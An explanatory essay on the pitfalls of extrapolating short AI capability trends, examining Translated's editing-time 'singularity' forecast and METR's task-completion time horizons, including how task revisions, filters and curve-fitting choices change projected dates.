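# Extrapolating linear trends from short runs of AI capability data

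## What it means to extend a trend line

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to future dates. In forecasts of AI progress, the curve is usually a straight line, often fitted to between four and twenty measurements, and the forecaster wants to know when it will reach some level, such as human performance. The translation company Translated made such a forecast in its 2022 report *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*. It found that the time professionals spend correcting machine translations had fallen along a "surprisingly linear" path since 2014. It projected that this time would fall to one second per word within several years, which is about what top translators need to check a colleague's faultless work.

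### Fitting the line

A capability measure is a number that stands for how well an AI system performs, such as a test score or an editing time. Plotted against the date, a run of such numbers has a simplest possible summary:

y = a + bt

Here t is the time since a chosen starting date, y is the height of the line at that time, a is its height at the start, and b is its slope, the change in y per year. Real measurements scatter around any line. A residual is the gap between a measurement and the line at the same date, and least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring treats misses above and below the line alike and gives more weight to one large miss than to several small ones.

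Suppose a test has six yearly results, from year 0 to year 5, and the fitted line is y = 20 + 6t. The line gives 38 points at year 3, so a model that scored 41 that year has a residual of 3. Reading the line at year 2.5, which gives 35 points, is interpolation, and measurements on both sides constrain the estimate. Reading the line at year 8 is extrapolation. No later measurements constrain that estimate, so it depends on the assumption that whatever produced the trend so far will continue.

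The threshold date is the date at which the line reaches a chosen target. Solving the equation for t gives

threshold date = (target − a) / b

For a target of 80 points, that is (80 − 20)/6, or ten years after the start. The data cover half of that distance.

Forecasting the threshold date involves dividing by the slope, and in a short series a single point can change the slope. Points at the two ends of the period have the most influence. If the last of the six results had been 7 points higher, the fitted slope would be 7 points a year instead of 6, and the threshold date would come about 15 months sooner. A last result 7 points lower would reduce the slope to 5 and delay the date by about 21 months. The same 7-point change in year 3 would change the slope by only 0.2. The newest model added to the chart is therefore one of the points that most affect the forecast. Underestimating the slope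 also delays the forecast date by more than overestimating it by the same amount advances it.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Some measures grow by a roughly constant factor in each period instead of a constant amount. This growth curves upward on an ordinary chart but becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. On that scale, the step from one minute to two minutes is as large as the step from one hour to two hours. The forecaster fits the line to the logarithm of the measure. With base-2 logarithms, the slope b is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 1/b years.

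The best-known example in AI comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model released in February 2025, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, about 200 times as long as 50 minutes. At that rate, models would reach month-long tasks after 7.6 doublings, or about 54 months, in the second half of 2029. The paper's own extrapolation gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031.

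The logarithmic chart makes it hard to see how large the increases along that line become. The first doubling after Claude 3.7 Sonnet adds 50 minutes, while the last one before the threshold adds more than 80 hours.

### Four measures

Translated's measure, Time to Edit (TTE), is the time a professional spends checking and correcting a machine-translated segment, divided by the number of words in the source text. Lower is better, but TTE cannot reach zero because even a perfect translation takes time to read.

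The time horizon in the example above is METR's measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by a human expert's completion time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. It describes the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%, though they grew at a similar pace.

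The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and tests on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, currently builds it from 41 benchmarks, as standard tests for AI models are called. The method goes back to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who borrowed it from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model m gets a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

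score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have taken several benchmarks, the overlaps tie the whole collection together, and a model from 2023 can share a scale with one that never took the same tests. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

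The best models had gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 scored about 2.65. Ho and colleagues extended that trend to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. They also fitted a conversion from capability to time horizon, by which a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. Growth that is linear on one measure can therefore be exponential on another, and calling AI progress "linear" means little without specifying the scale.

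Pretraining loss measures a model at an earlier stage of development, when it is learning to predict text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, so perfect prediction would score zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using this loss, also called log-perplexity, to compare developers, and published figures from OpenAI. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight segments to these figures, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

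The projected date for reaching a threshold seems to depend heavily on which of those two slopes is used. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old slope and less than five months at the new one.

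Pretraining loss also leaves out part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who tracked only the loss would have missed that improvement.

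### Why the series are short

Only a handful of models a year advance the state of the art, and evaluators do not measure all of them. Kwa and colleagues had 13 models for 2019 to 2025. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR warns readers not to treat its list as complete. In 2026, recent models without a measurement included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Tests also saturate, meaning that the best models succeed so often that scores no longer distinguish them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the 90% or so that human experts reach. A trend fitted to MMLU therefore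 has about four years of useful data. The time horizon was meant to last longer, but it also depends on having sufficiently hard tasks, and since May 2026 METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current task set.

Evaluators who replace a saturated test often cannot run every old model on the new one, which makes the trend line harder to extend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes expanding the test from 170 tasks to 228, after which METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and further models had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend.

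Forecasters then deliberately discard more points by building a frontier series, which keeps only the models that beat every earlier model when they came out. This makes sense because someone who asks when AI will be able to do a month's work cares about the best system available, and a cheap small model released last week is little evidence of that. But it leaves fewer points for fitting the trend line.

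| METR's task set | Models measured | State of the art at release |
|---|---|---|
| Original (170 tasks) | 33 | 17 |
| Revised (228 tasks) | 14 | 11 |

With so few points, the choice of starting year strongly affects the estimated trend. In the revised data, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (using the old estimates for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

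A frontier series can also obscure which company's progress it reflects. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that the ECI frontier began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's models did not do so until late 2025, when they also took the lead. On this reading, the frontier line combines the progress of different companies, and for a year or more at a time it may depend on the decisions of just one.

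The underlying data can be plentiful even when the trend line has few points. Translated drew on more than two billion edits by 136,000 translators, but those edits span eight years, and the forecast depends on the number of years. Averaging makes each yearly point extremely precise. If single edits scattered independently around their yearly mean by two seconds per word, the mean of 250 million of them would be off by roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from edit to edit. A new translation engine or a change in the kind of text that customers send shifts all of a year's edits together, and adding more edits from that year won't average the shift away. Estimating how large such shifts usually are requires more years of data. Similarly, METR's roughly 1,000 task runs per model yield one point, and the 1,324 test scores in Ho and colleagues'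 data reduce to 179 models, of which only the record-setters enter the forecast.

### What the forecasts are for

Sarma and colleagues treat trend extrapolation as one of several ways to forecast advanced AI, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They see value in it because it starts from observed data and because separate trends can be checked against each other. But it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They use METR's series to show how much the forecast depends on the trend chosen. Agents would manage week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the longer trend continues, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent one does.

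They advise using such dates to structure scenarios rather than optimising a plan around any one of them. A government agency might prepare for both dates and decide beforehand which observations would make it reconsider. For example, they suggest reconsidering once AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own.

According to Kaplan's summary, Pachocki proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Developers can apply such a limit without a forecast, because they only have to measure the model they have. But the people working on monitoring can use a trend line to estimate roughly how long they have before models reach the limit.

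## Editing time in machine translation and what it measures

The translation company Translated previewed its forecast at a machine translation conference in Orlando in 2022. It had timed professional translators as they checked and corrected machine translations, sentence by sentence, in its editing software, Matecat. TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) reports that Time to Edit averaged about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds by January 2023. At that rate, it would reach 1 second in about five years. Translated calls that point "singularity", when top professionals will spend no longer checking a machine's translation than checking a colleague's.

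### The projected date

Editing time fell by 1.5 seconds, from 3.5 to 2. Over the seven years from 2015 to 2022, that is 0.21 seconds a year, and at that rate a further fall of one second would take 4.7 years, until the middle of 2027. Counting eight years, up to the date of TNW's article, gives 0.19 seconds a year and a date in the spring of 2028. In a December 2022 press release, Translated (2022) estimated about six years, or the end of 2028. These dates agree about as well as the rounded numbers allow.

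Rounding alone can move the projected date by most of a year. If the 2022 average was 2.1 seconds instead of 2.0, the wait grows from 4.7 to 5.5 years, because the line falls more slowly and has further to go. At 1.9 seconds, the wait shrinks to 3.9 years. If checking faultless work takes 1.2 seconds per word, the line reaches the target 11 months sooner. These estimates all assume that the line stays straight down to reading speed.

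The MultiLingual trade report *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* puts average editing time at around 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 seconds in 2022. It gives the rate of decline as "a little more than one-tenth of a second per year" and projects that MT will reach human level in 2027 or 2028. These figures are inconsistent. A fall of nearly one second in five years is almost 0.2 seconds a year, and at 0.1 seconds a year the remaining second would take until about 2032. The yearly rate is probably the mistake, because the 2017 and 2022 values lie close to TNW's line.

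### From raw edits to a yearly average

Before averaging the data, Translated kept only completed jobs of high final quality, and within them only sentences that had a machine suggestion and no match in a translation memory (a store of earlier human translations). It also removed conversions between variants of one language, such as British to American English. Several of its other choices could change the shape of the trend line.

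Translated's oddest choice was to drop every sentence the translator left unedited, saying that such sentences "don't provide information about TTE". But TTE includes checking time, and the one-second target is the time it takes to check a translation that needs no editing, so the series excludes exactly the kind of sentence its target is based on.

In a small example of this effect, an editor checks 100 machine-translated sentences of equal length. Sentences that need no edit take 1 second per word, those that need a light edit take 2, and those that need a heavy edit take 4. Each time the engine improves, half of the sentences that needed a heavy edit need only a light one, and half of those that needed a light edit need none.

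| Improvements so far | No edit | Light edit | Heavy edit | Average, all sentences (s/word) | Average, edited sentences only (s/word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 75 | 20 | 5 | 1.35 | 2.40 |

The full average falls by 1.25 seconds and the edited-only average by 0.60. With further improvements, the full average approaches 1 second, while the edited-only average approaches only 2. The edited-only average can even rise while translations get better. If the first improvement had fixed only 20 of the light cases and no heavy ones, the full average would have fallen to 2.40 seconds and the edited-only average would have risen to 3.33.

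So this choice probably made Translated's reported progress look slower than it was. It also means the published series should level off above one second. The gap need not be as wide as in the table, since a five-second correction in a 25-word sentence adds only 0.2 seconds per word. But the distortion grows as engines improve. According to Translated's *The world’s most reliable AI translator*, professionals in 2026 rated 82% of the output of Lara 3, the company's current engine, as perfect. If translators left all of those sentences alone, a TTE series built by the 2022 rules would cover only the remaining 18%.

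Translated also dropped sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, treating them as signs of an interruption or unusual difficulty. Bad machine output leads to more of these slow edits, and there was more bad output in 2015, so the filter probably removed more real work from the early years and made the trend line slightly less steep. It also misses some interruptions, since the editing time for a 25-word sentence could include a four-minute phone call and still fall within the limit.

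Other researchers handle slow sentences differently. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) recorded one value of 1,482 seconds per word. They kept the sentence but limited the pause before the first edit to 10 seconds per word, and they warn that the choice of filter significantly affects the result.

The line covers only the six target languages that Translated kept, all with plentiful data and proven engines: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Translated's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, likewise limited his claim to the top ten languages and text of average complexity. He told TNW that some rare languages may never reach the point.

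Even among the six, a changing mix could make the trend line steeper or flatter. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, cites an experiment with banking and finance texts in which translators corrected 934 words an hour from German into French (3.9 seconds per word) but only 495 into Italian (7.3 seconds per word). A growing share of French work would lower the average time per word even if the machine translation did not improve.

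The data also exclude large customers, because their customised engines and translation memories bring editing times far below the average. Excluding them raises the whole trend line. The effect on its slope depends on how the customer base changed. If customers dropped out of the sample as they grew, the sample kept losing some of its easiest work, and the reported decline in editing time is too slow.

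The engine behind the suggestions changed twice. The earliest data come from Google's statistical system, which picked likely phrases from counts in bilingual texts, and the next from Google's neural network. The latest come mostly from ModernMT, Translated's own neural engine, which came into use in 2018 and learns from each correction as the translator works. Translated expected editing time to drop suddenly with each new engine, but found a smooth line. The company suggests that the drops were spread out over time because translators could choose when to switch engines.

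That explanation is plausible, but it makes the trend line harder to extend. Suppose a new engine saves one second per word and translators switch to it evenly over four years. Average editing time falls by 0.25 seconds per word each year, although neither engine improves, and it stops falling when the last translator has switched. Part of a smooth trend could therefore come from translators adopting an existing engine.

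Translators' freedom to choose when to use machine suggestions may also have raised average editing time. ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a commentary on the company's blog, explains that translators used suggestions only where these helped. As engines improved, translators may have begun to accept suggestions for harder texts.

### Better software, different translators and sheer volume

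Editing could have become faster even if machine output had not improved. Matecat changed over the years, and translators might have begun to let more errors through. Translated considers both effects negligible. For the software, it cites the fact that the time spent on perfect translations stayed stable. This is a sensible control, since a smoother interface or a general habit of hurrying would have shortened that time too. But translators only read and confirm a perfect sentence, so a feature that speeds up corrections, such as quicker term lookup, would reduce TTE without affecting the control.

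Translated measures final quality by counting errors per thousand words. In 2022, raw machine output had about 50. Review by a top translator reduced that to about 10, and a second review reduced it to 5. The quality translators delivered did not change significantly while Translated monitored it, so they are unlikely to have saved time by tolerating more mistakes. But some of this stability may be due to selection, because Translated had kept only jobs of high final quality.

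A change in who does the editing is harder to rule out. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, 2016), nine professional translators corrected Spanish translations of English news that nine engines of different quality had produced. The average editing time ranged from 4.06 to 5.03 seconds per word across engines, but from 2.86 to 6.36 across translators. The two fastest translators were also the most experienced.

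Translated assigns jobs with a ranking system that takes past performance into account. If that system had moved a tenth of the work from people as slow as the slowest of the nine to people as fast as the fastest, the average would have fallen by 0.35 seconds, more than the trend falls in a year and a half. Translators who stayed with Matecat throughout also gained years of practice at correcting machine output. The stable time for perfect translations is evidence against a general speed-up, but translators could have become better at making corrections without changing that time.

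Translated's remaining argument is that TTE has a low variance when averaged over many millions of sentences. But averaging cancels only the scatter of single edits, not shifts that affect a whole year at once. Estimating the size of those shifts requires more years of data.

More edits or more years of data would not reveal a change that keeps moving in one direction, such as growing experience, because its effect becomes part of the slope. If experience accounted for 0.05 seconds of the 0.21-second yearly decline, better translation alone would take about six years, rather than 4.7, to bring the average down to one second.

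### Editing time and quality in experiments

TTE indicates quality only if better translations take less time to correct. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn found that they do. They made their engines progressively worse by repeatedly halving the training data, and scored them with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the machine's wording matches a human reference translation. Each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.16 seconds less editing per word (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.21). The engine with the lowest score also led to the worst finished translations.

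However, the engines' BLEU scores ranged only from about 25 to 30. The fitted line would reach one second per word at a score of about 49, which is above the best engine's score by more than three times the observed range.

Zouhar and colleagues repeated the test with neural engines and found a much less consistent pattern. Fifteen professionals corrected Czech versions of English news, legal, audit and technical texts, and 17 others then reviewed the results. Across all 13 engines, each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.044 seconds more editing per word. Among the eight best engines, it was associated with 0.514 seconds less. The output of one engine with one of the highest BLEU scores took 8.0 seconds per word to correct, compared with 6.0 for translating from scratch. They conclude that the link between neural translation quality and editing time is weak and not straightforward.

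The study's design could have hidden a modest link between BLEU and editing time. Eight editors worked on each engine's output, one document apiece, and editors differ so much in speed that an engine's output could seem slow to edit because it happened to go to slow editors. BLEU is also a rough measure of quality. The human reference translation, which the editors could not tell apart from machine output, took the least time to edit, at 3.17 seconds per word compared with 4.10 for the fastest engine's output.

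Translated prefers timing people to counting their changes, and Terribile supports that preference with evidence from another company's production records. She analysed about 90 million words by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs. The share of characters that linguists changed did not correlate strongly with their speed, so it could not substitute for measuring time. But speed varied so much from job to job that she warns against relying on averages. Real work is also hard to time. The software deleted any pause of more than two minutes, which removed longer spells of research as well as coffee breaks.

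These studies support TTE as a reasonable sign of progress within one company, where very large samples even out the differences between individual editors. They give much less support to any particular number of seconds as a mark of quality. Translated's 2 seconds per word corresponds to 1,800 words an hour, about twice the speed that Sanchez-Torron and Koehn measured with their best engine. The difference may come from the translators, the texts or the filters as much as from the engine.

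### From one second to "singularity"

The forecast depends on two questionable assumptions: that an editing time of one second per word means a perfect translation, and that a perfect translation means singularity.

Checking good work can take longer than one second per word. Zouhar and colleagues measured three times that for human translations, partly because editors changed those too, though less than machine output. Professionals revise sentences that another professional considered finished. In a small experiment that Terribile cites, linguists revised a technical text that a subject expert had already corrected, working at 1,752 words an hour, or 2.1 seconds per word.

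Translated's target is also ambiguous. Its main report refers to a colleague's translation that needs no editing, while ModernMT allows for one that "may or may not require editing". Colleagues make mistakes, so under the second reading a machine could reach parity sooner, with an editing time well over one second.

Equal checking time does not establish equal quality either. In the review stage of their experiment, Zouhar and colleagues included one human translation and one uncorrected machine translation. Reviewers spent 5.31 seconds per word on the human version and 3.96 on the machine version, but they marked more serious errors in the machine version, with an average severity of 0.83 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 3. By Translated's criterion, the machine translation had already surpassed the human one. The test covered only 99 short passages, and the reviewers differed in speed,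 but it shows that people can review a worse text more quickly than a better one.

Editing time also gives little weight to errors that are quick to fix, even though some may do serious harm. Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) describes a French translation in a customer's archive that asked users to share their password with their team, where the English told them not to. A translator who notices the mistake can correct it in seconds. A translation that averages one second of editing per word could contain a few such errors among thousands of harmless sentences.

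The second step depends on the word "singularity", which commonly refers to the moment when machines become more intelligent than people. Translated connects translation to the singularity by noting that many AI researchers regard translation as the problem closest to general intelligence, because translating well requires a model of the world. That may be a reason to watch translation, but TTE in six well-resourced languages measures only translation.

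Translated's later results are evidence against a close link between translation skill and general intelligence. *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports blind evaluations in which an engine built only for translation beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading general-purpose models.

### The series after 2022

Translated has published no TTE series for the years after 2022. It has brought its forecast forward, changed the measure and then stopped giving a date.

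Translated's *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) still defined singularity as equal reviewing time but moved its arrival to 2025, about three years earlier than the 2022 press release had implied. It based the new date on an "early evaluation" of the next version of Lara and gave no TTE figures. Translated (2025) repeated the forecast in February, specifying the end of 2025.

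By then Translated was charting its progress in a different unit, errors per thousand words. Its *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* uses this unit to chart progress towards "language singularity" from January 2024 to January 2025. It compares Lara with median professionals and with the top 1%, on chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. Translated's *The Power of Languages* gives Lara's rate as 2.4 errors per thousand words.

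In 2022, 5 errors remained after two rounds of human review. If the two counts were comparable, Lara's uncorrected output would already have had fewer errors than the twice-reviewed work, yet Translated still placed singularity in the future. Either the texts and the counting methods differed, or a low error rate and a short reviewing time are separate milestones.

When Translated launched Lara 3 in July 2026, it relied on the share of sentences that at least two of three reviewers approved for professional use. It had already used this measure to compare the first Lara with rival engines. The launch statement gives no figure for time to edit (TTE) and does not claim that singularity has arrived. Translated still recommends TTE to customers for measuring their own projects, but gives no values for it.

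Undated pages on Translated's website give two more definitions of singularity. *Time to Edit (TTE)* defines it as the goal at which editing time "approaches zero", which is impossible because the measure includes reading time. *The Future of AI Translation* defines it as output that nobody can distinguish from a top translator's. *AI Singularity in Translation* calls the timeline "a subject of debate" and mentions experts who expect TTE to fall substantially within the next decade.

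The year 2025 ended without an announcement that the singularity forecast for that year had arrived. The original forecast date, in 2027 or 2028, is still ahead, but the trend behind it could already be checked against a current average from Translated, calculated by the 2022 rules. If the trend has continued, TTE should be between about 1.1 and 1.3 seconds per word in December 2026.

OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) reported in March that editing takes close to 2 seconds per word "today", but that is the average from 2022. If 2 seconds were still the current figure, editing time would not have fallen for more than three years. The average decline since 2015 would be only about 0.14 seconds a year, and a line with that slope would reach one second in 2033, not in four years.

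## Keeping the measure comparable over time

Unlike Translated, METR published old and new estimates for the same models when it revised its measure, which lets readers calculate how much a revision alone can change a trend.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first gives every task a length in human working time. It pays professionals to do the task as fast as they can, discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). Attempts of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours, while their ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate.

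Each model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to these results. In a March post by Alexander Barry, METR (2026) gives the formula as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and σ is the same kind of S-shaped function as in the ECI. The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

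p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

For a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on 12-minute tasks, 64% on half-hour tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks.

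METR first estimates a horizon for every model without using release dates, then fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. The exponential growth is therefore a pattern in the results, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, and the curve-fitting does not impose it. But anything that changes the estimated horizons also changes the line, including the choice of tasks, the human times and the shape of the success curve.

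A model's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Running the same task eight times therefore adds much less information than running eight different tasks.

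### How a revision can steepen the trend

Suppose a new version of a test relates to the old one by

log h(new) = c + λ log h(old)

If λ is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. If λ is 1.2, each doubling on the old test counts as 1.2 doublings on the new one, and the doubling time falls by a sixth even though no model has changed.

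METR's revision of January 2026, from Time Horizon 1 to Time Horizon 1.1, seems to have stretched the scale in this way. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. METR lists both estimates for seven models:

| Model | Original task set (minutes) | Revised task set (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
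| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revised task set lowered the estimated horizons of the oldest models and raised those of the newest. In the 29 months from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the original tasks and 61-fold on the revised ones. The measured gains from one model to the next changed even more. The second GPT-4's horizon was 57% longer than the first's on the original tasks, but 3% longer on the revised ones.

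The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a cut of roughly 20%. This raises the number of doublings per year by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8, although METR describes the change as 20% faster progress. A forecaster who starts from Claude Opus 4.5 would now expect a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 21 months instead of 28.

The new doubling time is just inside the 95% confidence interval of the old one (129 to 211 days). This is less reassuring than it appears, because METR's interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 170 original tasks stayed in the set, 102 of them unchanged. METR thinks it likely that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the revised trend therefore measures a slightly different quantity.

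METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the original tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either program, and METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation. The switch cannot explain the 35% fall in the March 2023 GPT-4's horizon, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria.

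Costa (2026) tested directly for a stretch in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence up to August 2026. Using seven models with both estimates, Costa put λ at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one model gives a value between 1.126 and 1.275. A λ of 1.206 would by itself reduce a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which is most of the drop to the 131 days that METR found. The January estimates in the table give a slightly higher λ of about 1.26. Costa's figure may be lower because of a correction that METR made in March.

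Seven models are too few to measure the stretch well. Costa calculates that an analyst would need about 31 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% stretch. The two GPT-4 models are also below ten minutes while the other five are between one and five hours, so the GPT-4 models largely determine the estimate. Costa recommends choosing models for such comparisons that cover the whole range of the old test. Developers withdraw old models, so an evaluator needs to plan the comparison before the old test saturates.

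The correction is hard to check against other evidence. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks, human times and scoring rules, so an error in any of these would affect all of them.

### What happens near the top of the test

An evaluator needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to measure it precisely. The revised task set has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but none takes more than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

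The extra tasks considerably narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was already close to the limit of what the new set could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Model and task set | Estimate | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
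|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revised | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, revised | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |

At 131 days per doubling, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about 16 months of progress. Its upper end, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the success curve beyond the data. A forecaster who includes this model in a trend is therefore relying on a point that is partly extrapolated.

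With so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. Until March 2026, METR's fitting code mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every success curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 5 hours with a β of 0.86 and 6.3 hours with a β of 0.75. For weak models the error tended to lower the horizon, and both effects steepened the trend. Correcting the error reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023.

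The curve has another weakness that METR has not fixed. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail these, and fitting the failures makes the curve shallower. When METR improved Claude Opus 4.6's results by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A handful of tasks can affect a model's measured horizon as much as the curve does. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from leaving out the public machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR sees the drop as an example of how noisy a small test can be.

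The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam include many who were lucky. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 should be 25–40% lower, though METR warns that the uncertainty is very large.

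Most of these changes reduce the newest horizons and affect older ones less. If METR and its critics are right about them, the recent slope is somewhat too steep. The effect is modest on a logarithmic scale, where a cut of 25–40% corresponds to two to three months of progress. But the newest point strongly influences a short trend, and near saturation it is also the least reliable.

### The longer task set of November 2026

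METR stopped adding points to its old chart after May 2026. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new round adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about one working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

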